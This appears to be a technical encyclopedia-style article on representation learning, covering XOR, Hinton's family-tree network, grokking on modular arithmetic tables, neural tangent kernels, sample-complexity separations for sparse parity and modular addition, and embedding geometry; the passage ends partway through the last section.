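# Representation learning and generalisation in neural networks: how learned features make a task easy or hard

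## What an internal representation is and what it means to generalise

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how systems can learn useful descriptions of their input, which engineers once had to design. A neural network learns these descriptions during ordinary training. It takes in raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the index of a word, turns it in stages into lists of numbers, and computes an answer from the last list. These lists are its internal representation of the input. A network generalises when it also answers correctly for inputs that were not in its training data. Many networks fit their training data perfectly but fail on new inputs. Training accuracy does not distinguish them from networks that generalise, and much research looks for the difference in the representation.

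Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, observed that a learning method's performance depends heavily on the features it works from, and that much of the work in applied machine learning therefore went into designing features by hand. They count a representation as good if it is useful as input to a supervised predictor, a model that learns from examples with known answers. By that definition, a representation's quality depends on the task, so one that works well for naming the objects in a photograph may work poorly for judging how far away they are.

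### Layers, encoder and readout

A feedforward network is a chain of functions. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*,

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))).

Each function in the chain is a layer, and n is the depth. The last function is the output layer and the others are hidden layers. Each component of a layer's output is a unit, and its value for a particular input is its activation. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each component, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear step, the whole chain would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix and adding a single set of biases.

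Since the last layer of a classifier is usually linear, everything before it can go under one symbol:

f(x) = W φ(x).

Here φ is the encoder, φ(x) is the representation of x, and the matrix W is the readout, with one row of weights for each possible answer. (If one component of φ(x) always equals 1, W includes the biases too.) The output is the answer whose row gives the highest score. A feature is a property of the input that can be read from φ(x), either from one unit or along a direction, meaning a weighted sum of several units.

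Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent repeatedly measures the error on the training examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes those directions for the hidden layers by passing error signals backwards from the output. The encoder and readout therefore change together, and one cannot tell from a fall in the error which of them improved.

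Inputs such as words or people have no natural numerical form, so a network usually receives each one as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that symbol and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a weight matrix by this vector picks out one column, which is the symbol's embedding. Any two one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so the input doesn't indicate that 4 is close to 5 or that an aunt resembles an uncle. Any systematic similarity between the embeddings of two symbols therefore comes from training.

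For a chain X → Y → Z, information theory guarantees that Z carries no more information about X than Y does, so no layer of an encoder can add information about the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) discusses how an encoder can still help. Its layers rearrange the information until a linear readout can use it. For example, the pixels of a photograph already contain enough information to determine whether it shows a lion, but no weighted sum of the pixels gives the answer.

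Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe to measure how far the rearranging has progressed. They freeze the network, take the activations h at one layer, and fit a separate classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict the labels, where softmax turns scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of sixteen blocks. Part of that fall may be due to later probes receiving more inputs, because Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image and the number of channels grows with depth. But error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks with the same number of channels, which extra inputs cannot explain.

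A network can get a good probe score without having learned anything. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network, with random weights, cut probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

### XOR, worked by hand

The smallest problem that needs an encoder is exclusive-or (XOR), where the answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR is also addition modulo 2, so it is a small example of the modular arithmetic used in much of this field.

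| x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A training set is linearly separable if some linear rule classifies all of it correctly. On the raw inputs, such a rule outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The first three rows of the table require b < 0, w2 + b ≥ 0 and w1 + b ≥ 0. Adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≥ −b > 0. The fourth row requires w1 + w2 + b < 0, so no weights classify all four rows correctly. Grosse's lecture notes *Linear Classification* give a geometric version. The line between the two positive points crosses the line between the two negative points at (0.5, 0.5), which would have to belong to both classes.

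Suppose we add the product x1·x2 as a third feature. The sum x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals XOR in every row, and with a bias of −0.5 its sign gives the class. In the notation above, φ(x) = (x1, x2, x1·x2, 1) and W = (1, 1, −2, −0.5), so the readout is still linear and only the representation has changed.

In their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained the difficulty of XOR in terms of similarity. A network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but XOR requires the same output for the patterns that overlap least. Adding a hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on changes which patterns count as similar. Gradient descent can learn a unit that serves the same purpose. One run solved XOR after 558 sweeps through the four patterns, with a hidden unit that came on when both inputs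 were off, rather than when both were on as in the hand-built solution. Rumelhart and his co-authors saw training get stuck only twice in hundreds of attempts.

A good representation has to make the classes separable and also lead the learner to the right answer on inputs it has not seen. Suppose the training set leaves out (1, 1) from the same four rows. On the raw inputs, every linear rule that fits the three training rows wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1), by the inequality just derived. Adding the feature x1·x2 makes the right answer possible, but the training data do not determine its weight, because the feature is zero in all three rows. A preference for small weights would set that weight to zero and again give the wrong answer. If the encoder instead produces the single feature s = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, two training rows, (0, 0) and (0, 1), are enough, because any threshold on s that separates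 them also classifies the other two rows correctly.

The same tension appears in real data. In *Linear separability and feature design*, Fleuret describes a linear classifier that separates handwritten eights from other digits. Adding products of randomly chosen pixel pairs to the 784 pixels lowered the error on both training and test images but widened the gap between the two errors. In his opposite example, the class of a point in the plane depends only on its distance from a centre. Replacing the two coordinates with that distance discarded information but improved predictions learned from noisy labels.

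In all these cases, a person who knew the answer supplied the feature. Grosse concedes in the notes that there is no recipe for finding good features, and then turns to networks that learn them.

### Lookup tables and rules

The training set contains the examples that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. The test set contains examples that the experimenter withholds from training to measure accuracy on new inputs. Many authors call it held-out or validation data.

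Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. A lookup table that stores the answers to half of them is right on all of that half, but it offers nothing better than a random guess on the other half, which is right about once in 97 times. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 97 if the result is 97 or more" is right on every question. The table and the rule give the same answers on the stored half. A network has a memorising solution when its weights fit the training examples without capturing the rule behind them, and a generalising solution when its weights compute the rule. The lookup table is only an analogy for memorisation, because a memorising network need not keep its answers in separate slots.

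Something other than training error must therefore determine which of the two kinds of solution the network learns. One candidate is weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training. With plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises. A weight stays large only if shrinking it would increase the error.

The form of the code is another candidate. Bengio and colleagues contrast one-hot codes with distributed ones, in which each input corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten binary units can distinguish 1,024 inputs, where a one-hot code would need 1,024 units. Sharing features between inputs matters more than this saving in units. What the network learns about a feature applies at once to every input that has it, whereas with a one-hot code each example teaches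 the network about only one input.

### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration that a network can learn such a code. Earlier experiments had shown sensible generalisation with distributed patterns, but the experimenters had chosen the patterns themselves, giving similar ones to similar concepts. Hinton wanted gradient descent to find the patterns.

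His material was two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, identical in shape. Facts took the form of triples (person 1, relationship, person 2), such as (Colin, aunt, Margaret), with twelve relationships from father to niece. The network had to produce the third term from the first two. There were 104 such questions. (Later authors count 112 triples in the same trees. The difference arises because Colin, Charlotte and their two Italian counterparts each have two aunts and two uncles, and Hinton counted each pair of correct answers as one case.)

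The network received each person as a one-hot vector, so all pairs of people were, in Hinton's words, "equally similar". The 24 input units for people fed one group of 6 units, and the 12 input units for relationships fed another. The network had to learn its codes in these two groups. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and then 24 output units, one per person. This gives 576 connections, not counting biases. Because only six units encoded the 24 people, the network could not give each person a separate unit.

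Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases for 1,500 sweeps, with a weight decay of 0.2% after each update. It then answered all 100 correctly. He tested it on the remaining four cases and repeated the procedure from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, *Nature*) reports four out of four and does not mention a second run.

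The weights from the people to their six units show how the network encoded each person. Unit 1 mostly separated English from Italian. Most of the other units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had nearly the same code. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The input and output vectors contained none of these properties.

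No unit for person 1 encoded sex, because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds no useful information. By contrast, one of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of person 2. Training produced the features needed to answer the questions and left out a real property of person 1 that was not needed.

Such a code lets the network answer new questions because the later layers work on features rather than names. Hinton gives the example of a unit that turns on when person 1 is old and the relationship links people of the same age. The unit then favours old people as answers, which he calls a micro-inference. A fact about one couple strengthens this inference, which then applies to every other couple.

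Direct associations between names would have failed. In each test case, the first person had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one, so the correlation between that person and the correct answer was negative. Hinton also noticed that in all four test cases the output unit for the corresponding person in the other family came on slightly. This error would be expected if the two trees share a code, but not if the network stored each fact separately.

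The evidence is thin by present standards, consisting of eight test answers, seven of them right, and a reading of the weights. Hinton did not alter the units to check that the answers depended on them. Paccanaro and Hinton later acknowledged, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, that the system had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from the training set. Their own method gives each person a vector and each relationship a matrix that maps one person's vector close to another's. After training on 84 of the 112 triples, it could generally complete all of them. So the 1986 network showed that gradient descent can find the right features, but not that it does so reliably or from few examples.

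### Tables with hidden cells

Hinton's task can be written as a table, with people down the side, relationships along the top and four of the filled cells hidden. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) uses tables of the same kind, filled in by exact mathematical rules. Each table lists a∘b for every pair of elements a and b, where ∘ might be addition modulo 97, division modulo 97 or the composition of permutations. The experimenter hides some cells at random, trains a network on the others, and tests it on the hidden ones.

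The network receives each element as a separate abstract symbol, without digits or ordering. Some operations that look different to a person are therefore the same task for the network. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, because each of those numbers is a power of one fixed number and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Consistent with this, Power and colleagues found that networks needed about the same share of the table to generalise on subtraction as on division. A table's structure makes it easy or hard to learn, and the network has to recover that structure from how the symbols interact.

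Their network was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 2 layers, a width of 128, 4 attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings. The best-known run used division modulo 97. That table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, since division by zero has no answer, and the training set contained half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the hidden cells showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

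In between, the run looked like overfitting. The loss on the hidden cells, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes, rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, then began to fall. Anyone who stopped training when this loss got worse, as is common practice, would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues named the late improvement grokking.

That delay was so long partly because of the set-up. For this run they left out weight decay and extended training to a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin; most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000. They found late generalisation typical when the training set was close to the smallest that worked at all. With more data, accuracy on the training and hidden cells rose closer together. On some tables, the network never generalised within the allotted steps.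 For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training cells but did not generalise even with 95% of the table to learn from.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines grokking as delayed generalisation after interpolation, where interpolation means a perfect fit to the training set. To count cases, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, dates memorisation to the first step with training accuracy above 99% and grokking to the first step with test accuracy above 95%. Of 356 completed runs on two modular tasks, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps, and the gap between memorisation and grokking ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

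*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) counts a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reaches 70%. In the study's transformer, which has about 12,000 weights, held-out accuracy closely followed training accuracy during the transition. A reported rate of grokking can therefore include runs with hardly any delay, in which case it measures whether networks generalised, regardless of how late.

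The delay in grokking is useful because it separates memorisation from generalisation. In conventional training, the two often develop at the same time, as *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) notes. A grokking run provides two snapshots of the same network that are both perfect on the training set, but the earlier one is near chance on new inputs and the later one is near perfect. The architecture and data are the same in both, so the difference must lie in the weights, and researchers can compare the representations directly. Power and colleagues saw an early sign of such a change when they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers lay in a ring, which later work traced to Fourier features.

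Small tables also suit this comparison because their rule is exact, so researchers can work out which features would compute it and look for them. No one can write down the correct features for recognising a dog. The tables are also finite. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 cells, so a researcher can run a trained network on every cell and measure its accuracy exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. Ootani's model is also small enough to retrain many times, which matters because the random starting conditions alone can determine whether a run generalises.

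Photographs and sentences contain similarities that a network can use from the first training step, whereas the symbols in an algorithmic table have none until training creates them. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tables, so the delay is neither unique to arithmetic nor inevitable there. They attribute its dramatic form on the tables to representation learning. If they are right, the effect of learned features is close to its strongest on these tasks and may well be smaller on natural data.

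## When learned features need fewer examples than fixed ones

One way to compare learned features with fixed ones is to count the training examples each needs to reach the same error on new inputs. This count is the method's sample complexity on the task. Theorists understand it best for methods with fixed features, but for a few tasks they can prove that learned features need far fewer examples.

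### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

Suppose the encoder φ stays fixed and training adjusts only the readout. If training also favours small readout weights, φ affects the result only through the similarity it gives to each pair of inputs. A kernel is the function that returns this similarity:

K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′),

which is the sum of the products of matching features. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the m training inputs,

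f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₘK(x, xₘ),

and training only sets the weights c₁ to cₘ. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, call an algorithm a kernel method if its predictions have this form and its kernel is settled before it receives any data. The second condition matters because one can write any trained model in this form by choosing a suitable kernel afterwards.

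A network in which every weight moves can still behave like a kernel method, provided the weights move only slightly. Let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values. For small changes,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so the gradient acts as a fixed feature vector with one component per weight. The corresponding kernel,

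K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

is the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under it if a small change of weights that raises the output for one also tends to raise it for the other.

The approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, provided the starting weights have a standard random scale. In that limit, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the same function as regression with the neural tangent kernel. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, tested how far this holds for a network with 50,000 hidden units and 25 input dimensions. The network's error matched the kernel's until the training set became large, when the network's finite width made the two differ.

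### Two regimes of training

In the fixed-feature regime, also called the lazy or kernel regime, a network's features hardly change from their starting values during training. In the feature-learning or rich regime, they change to suit the task. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, distinguish the two by the gradients defined above, which stay constant during training in the first regime and change in the second. A very wide network can be in either regime, depending on how its starting weights and learning rates scale with width.

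As a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights shrinks to zero, gradient descent in the fixed-feature regime approaches the solution it would reach without the penalty. Whittle and colleagues proved that in the feature-learning regime, the same penalty changes the solution even in that limit. Results about regularised kernels therefore may not hold for networks that learn features.

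Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, point out that internal representations do not depend on the training labels in the neural network Gaussian process, one limit of wide networks. The neural tangent kernel lets the labels change these representations, but only slightly. They regard feature learning as central to why real networks need fewer samples than the Gaussian process limit predicts, and describe a full theory of feature learning as an open research problem.

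There is some dispute over how fundamentally learned features differ from fixed ones. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos, which expresses the output of any model trained by idealised gradient descent as a sum over training examples, weighted by gradient similarities accumulated along the training path. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that gradient descent selects features from a space the architecture has already fixed, rather than inventing new ones. But the kernel formed by these accumulated similarities depends on the data, and they accept that practical networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins. Whether training selects the right feature or invents it makes little difference to the number of examples needed.

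### A learning curve for fixed features

For a fixed kernel, Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the average error on new inputs. It breaks the kernel into eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns over the inputs that are uncorrelated with one another under the data distribution. Each has an eigenvalue ηⱼ, which measures how strongly the pattern contributes to the kernel. Any function the kernel can express is a weighted sum of these patterns. When all the eigenvalues are positive, the expected squared error is

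E = 1/(1 − γ) · Σⱼ ηⱼ (κ²wⱼ² + σ²mηⱼ) / (κ + mηⱼ)²,

with κ = λ + Σⱼ κηⱼ / (κ + mηⱼ) and γ = Σⱼ mηⱼ² / (κ + mηⱼ)².

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | number of training examples |
| ηⱼ | eigenvalue of pattern j |
| wⱼ | coefficient of pattern j in the target, scaled so that ηⱼwⱼ² is the target's power along that pattern |
| σ² | variance of the noise in the training labels |
| λ | strength of the penalty on large weights (the ridge) |
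| κ | the level that mηⱼ must exceed before pattern j is mostly learned |
| γ | a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much predictions vary from one training set to another |

The quantity κ appears on both sides of its equation, so one has to solve for it. It exceeds λ because the patterns that the data have not determined act as an extra penalty.

Averaged over training sets, the fitted function recovers a fraction mηⱼ/(mηⱼ + κ) of the target's component along pattern j. The fraction is one half when mηⱼ equals κ and nine tenths when mηⱼ is nine times κ. Patterns with larger eigenvalues therefore need fewer examples, an ordering that Canatar and colleagues call spectral bias. The second term in the formula is the error added by noise, which can make the total error rise for a while as examples are added.

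The simplest case has N patterns with equal eigenvalues, no noise and no ridge. With m examples, the error is 1 − m/N of its starting value. It falls linearly and reaches zero only when there are as many examples as patterns, even if the target consists of just one pattern.

A target is thus easier for a given kernel when more of the target's power lies in patterns with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment and measure it with the cumulative power C(r), the share of the target's power in the r patterns with the largest eigenvalues. For the same kernel and noise-free data, a target with higher C(r) at every r has lower relative error at every training-set size.

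With the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, telling handwritten 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs, but C(r) rose faster for 0 and 1. The formula comes from a statistical physics method that assumes a large training set, yet it closely matched the measured errors even for small training sets. So fixed features can work well on real images if the target suits them. The formula also implies that a useful change to the features would move the target's power into patterns with large eigenvalues.

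### Three coordinates out of forty

In the sparse parity task, each input has n coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of them, and the learner does not know which k. With n = 2 and k = 2, this is the XOR problem in different notation. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 possible triples of coordinates.

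On such inputs, a fully connected network's neural tangent kernel depends only on how many coordinates two inputs have in common. The product of any three coordinates is an eigenfunction of this kernel, and all 9,880 such products have the same eigenvalue because renumbering the coordinates leaves the kernel unchanged. Even if the kernel had no other eigenfunctions, the equal-eigenvalue case above implies a relative error of about 1 − m/9,880 after m examples, so 1,000 examples would remove only about a tenth of the error.

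Now suppose a network has found the three coordinates and ignores the other 37, which leaves only eight input patterns. Seeing all eight takes about 22 random examples on average, and a lookup table with eight rows then gives the right answer for all 1.1 trillion inputs. If the representation contains the product itself, one example is enough to determine the sign of the readout.

Very few labelled examples contain enough information to identify the triple. Any wrong triple has a 1/2 chance of giving the same label as the right one on a random input, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong triples that still fit all the labels is 9,879/2²⁰, which is less than 0.01. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that, in general, about k log n examples suffice for a learner with unlimited computing time.

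A kernel designed around coordinates 3, 17 and 28 would learn the parity task almost at once, but only if those were the coordinates that determined the label. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that no fixed kernel achieves low squared error on the task unless the number of examples grows at least in proportion to nᵏ. For n = 40 and k = 3, nᵏ is 64,000, though the theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality. A larger network or longer training does not help as long as the features stay fixed.

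Barak and colleagues give a related limit that holds even with unlimited data. It applies to any D fixed features whose vector has length at most 1, combined with a readout whose weight vector has length at most R. If D·R² is less than ε² times the number of possible subsets, then the expected hinge loss exceeds 1 − ε for some subset. (Hinge loss is a training penalty that equals 1 when the output is always zero.) For n = 40, k = 3 and ε = 1/2, this happens whenever D·R² is below 2,470. Very small networks nevertheless solve parity tasks, so their features must have changed.

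Both limits depend on the measure of error. Barak and colleagues note that better sample bounds are possible near the neural tangent kernel for a training procedure closer to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The limits also depend on the inputs being uniformly random. If the input distribution reveals which coordinates matter, for example because they always agree, networks can learn parities efficiently.

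### The cost of finding the coordinates

The comparison so far leaves out the work of finding the three coordinates. This is hard because a rule that uses two of the right coordinates and one wrong one is correct half the time, the same as a rule with three wrong ones. Barak and colleagues relate this to the statistical query model, in which a learner receives only noisy averages over the data rather than single examples. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients fits this model. A learner in the model that makes T queries with error tolerance τ can solve the task only if T/τ² is at least of order nᵏ, which is hardly better than trying every subset of k coordinates.

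The restriction to noisy averages matters because, with noise-free labels, a learner can treat each example as an equation and solve the system by Gaussian elimination, using about n examples and n³ steps. This method fails if even a few labels are wrong. Neural networks do not appear to use it, since they can learn from much noisier labels. Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random in a task with n = 50 and k = 3, and a network with 100 hidden units still learned the coordinates.

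The first gradient already contains the signal that gradient descent uses. Consider one hidden unit that starts with all its weights equal to 1 and outputs zero when its summed input is negative. The gradient for coordinate i is the correlation between the label multiplied by xᵢ and whether most of the inputs are positive. The label is the product of the k hidden coordinates, so multiplying it by xᵢ leaves a product of k − 1 coordinates if i is one of them and k + 1 if it is not. Whether most of the inputs are positive correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the weights on the hidden coordinates get larger updates.

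This difference, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, is only of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples, a factor of n fewer than the fixed-kernel bound. For odd k the units also need bias terms, because the majority vote is uncorrelated with a product of an even number of coordinates.

Barak and colleagues used this to prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns the task. The theorem covers even k and odd n, a special random initialisation with weights of +1 and −1, and a width that grows with k but not with n. It also requires a batch of more than nᵏ fresh examples at each step, which is as many as a fixed kernel needs in total. The theorem therefore shows that a small network can find the features, but not that it needs fewer examples than a fixed kernel.

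The experiments went further than the proof. In 15 network configurations, with n up to 30 and k up to 4, there was at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the random starts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Batches could be as small as a single example. Networks with weight decay also learned from fixed training sets much smaller than nᵏ, and some of these runs showed grokking.

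Edelman and colleagues showed how network size, training time and data trade off against one another. If a network has r weights, trains for T steps, and estimates its gradients from about m examples, then r × T × m must exceed roughly half the number of subsets, multiplied by the desired probability of success. Otherwise, for at least one subset, training proceeds as if the labels carried no information. With 9,880 subsets, any ordinary network easily meets this requirement, but it becomes hard to meet as n and k grow.

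They also proved that a wider network can need fewer examples. In their construction, each hidden unit starts connected to only s of the n inputs. When s is a fixed multiple of k, about n² examples suffice, up to factors that depend on k, but the width must grow as (n/s)ᵏ. Most units start with unhelpful connections, but a wide network is likely to contain a few that are connected to the right coordinates, and these units learn from less data. Wide networks with sparse starting weights also improved results on 16 real classification tasks with tabular data and sometimes beat tuned random forests, a standard method for such data, which is modest evidence that the effect extends beyond parity.

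### How much of an addition table a kernel needs

Mohamadi and colleagues proved a similar separation for modular addition, which they treat as both classification and regression. In classification, the network receives a and b and chooses the answer c, so there are p² possible examples. In regression, it receives a triple (a, b, c) and has to output p if a + b ≡ c (mod p) and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples.

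Their lower bound applies to kernels that treat all symbols alike. For some constant C that does not depend on p, if the training set contains fewer than C·p² examples in the classification version, or C·p³ in the regression version, the expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of always outputting zero. Such a kernel method therefore needs at least a fixed share of the table to get below that error, however large the table is.

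The proof depends on the inputs being one-hot. Independently shuffling the names of the rows, columns and answers produces a different table, but a network with randomly drawn starting weights is not initially biased towards either table, so on average it does equally well on both. A kernel that is good at modular addition must therefore be equally good at every shuffled version. With m examples, however, its predictions are always combinations of just m similarity functions, which cannot closely approximate so many different tables at once.

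The symmetry holds throughout training, even while features change. It is harmful only when the kernel is fixed, because a network that learns features can adapt them to the particular table it is given. A fixed kernel can still memorise the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, in the regression version, the neural tangent kernel of their network can fit any consistent set of training labels once the width is somewhat larger than m/p. A network whose features have not yet changed would therefore be expected to reach low training error but generalise poorly, and they offer this as an explanation of the early phase of grokking.

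For learned features they proved an upper bound. The network has two layers, squares the activations of its hidden units, and has a width of at least 8p. Suppose it fits the regression training set perfectly and its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Its error on the whole table, relative to always outputting zero, is then at most of order

(p²/m) · log³ m,

leaving out a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. About p² of the p³ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which is a share of 1/p. The proof includes an explicit solution built from sines and cosines whose weights do not grow with p. For classification, a similar argument gives p^(5/3) examples out of p², a share of p^(−1/3).

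For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 of the 9,409 cells, or 22%. The share falls slowly, to 10% at p = 1,000. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal at this size. In the regression bound, log³ m alone exceeds 2,500 when m is the full 912,673 triples, so the bound guarantees nothing for p = 97 unless the hidden constant is tiny. The constant C in the lower bound is also unspecified. The theorems therefore show how the gap between the two requirements grows with p, but they can't be used to predict how much of a small table a network needs.

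The lower bound applies only to squared error, and a model can have a large squared error yet still rank the right answer first every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for accuracy but have not proved one. The upper bound applies to any solution with small weights but does not guarantee that training finds one. In their experiments, gradient descent with a very weak penalty on the largest weight found such solutions, and the largest weight stayed about the same as p grew. Without the penalty, a few weights increased with p.

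The size of the largest weight is a rather specific measure of complexity. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, work with the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in feature space that the data support strongly enough to outweigh the ridge. For fixed features with eigenvalues μⱼ it is

d = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))².

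Theories based on the neural tangent kernel compute d from the gradients at random initialisation. Kharel and colleagues instead use the gradients after training, with a correction for curvature, and bound the gap between training and test error by a quantity of order √(d/m). Training can compress the gradients into fewer directions, which lowers d and tightens the bound. However, their test error is measured on new noisy labels for the same inputs, so it does not measure accuracy on the hidden cells of a table. Their d also can't be computed until the network has been trained.

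### When learned features do worse

Parity and modular addition each have a small hidden structure that fully explains the labels. When the structure is weak or the labels are noisy, changing the features can do harm. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found exact conditions for this in a simple model. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear step, and its features still change during training. They took a single gradient step in an infinitely wide deep linear network, then compared two readouts fitted with a ridge penalty, one on the original features and one on the updated features.

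Let K be the matrix of similarities between training inputs at the start and y the list of training labels. After one step, the similarity matrix at a given layer is

K + a (Ky)(Ky)ᵀ.

The number a grows with the square of the learning rate and with depth, in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 for the first three layers. The step adds one feature, Ky, which points in the direction suggested by the labels. In the learning-curve formula, this strengthens the pattern that the target seems to follow. Because the labels contain noise, the new feature does too.

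The updated features give the original features' predictions multiplied by a constant that is at least 1. A ridge penalty shrinks predictions towards zero, and the multiplication partly reverses this. It brings the average prediction closer to the truth but also magnifies the errors caused by noise.

Whether the trade pays depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin draw inputs in D dimensions with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. The number ρ measures how far the target depends on that special direction, σ² is the label noise, and ψ is the ratio of examples to dimensions, which is below 1. They proved that suitably tuned updated features beat every ridge estimator on the original ones when

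(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³].

With one example for every five dimensions and γ = 10, the condition holds when the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ² is between about 0.13 and 0.48. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learned features may also have an advantage outside this range. As γ grows, the upper limit disappears and the lower one falls towards 0.06.

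If all directions have equal variance or the target does not depend on the special direction, no amount of this feature learning beats a well-tuned ridge estimator on the original features. A fixed, substantial amount can do worse. Bhandarkar and Hanin identify settings where the updated features give higher error than the original ones, even when each estimator uses its best ridge strength.

These results cover one gradient step in a linear network, which cannot form the products that parity requires. The failure on inputs with equal variance in all directions may be specific to linear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite a 2022 analysis by Jimmy Ba and colleagues of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, trained on such inputs. In those networks, a single large enough gradient step improved on fixed features.

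## Predicting generalisation from the geometry of number embeddings

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied where a simplified network's number embeddings lie relative to one another, and derived from this the share of a particular small table that the network needs in order to generalise. The bounds for modular addition do not give this share. Liu and colleagues argue that a network generalises on such tables because its embeddings take on a structure that matches the arithmetic. Their argument is close to a proof for the toy model, but for larger networks it rests mostly on structure and accuracy appearing at about the same time.

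### A network that adds embeddings

The toy model gives each number a trainable embedding, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small multilayer network:

(a, b) → Dec(Eₐ + E_b).

The task is ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to p − 1, without a modulus. Because a + b and b + a count as the same question, there are p(p + 1)/2 questions, or 55 for p = 10. In the regression version, the target for each answer c is a fixed random vector Y_c. The targets for 14 and 15 are no more alike than those for 14 and 2, so the targets contain no information about numerical order.

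The decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, then 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are the same input as far as the decoder is concerned. A network that has learned 6 + 8 from its training set must therefore also answer 5 + 9 correctly:

Dec(E₅ + E₉) = Dec(E₆ + E₈) = Y₁₄.

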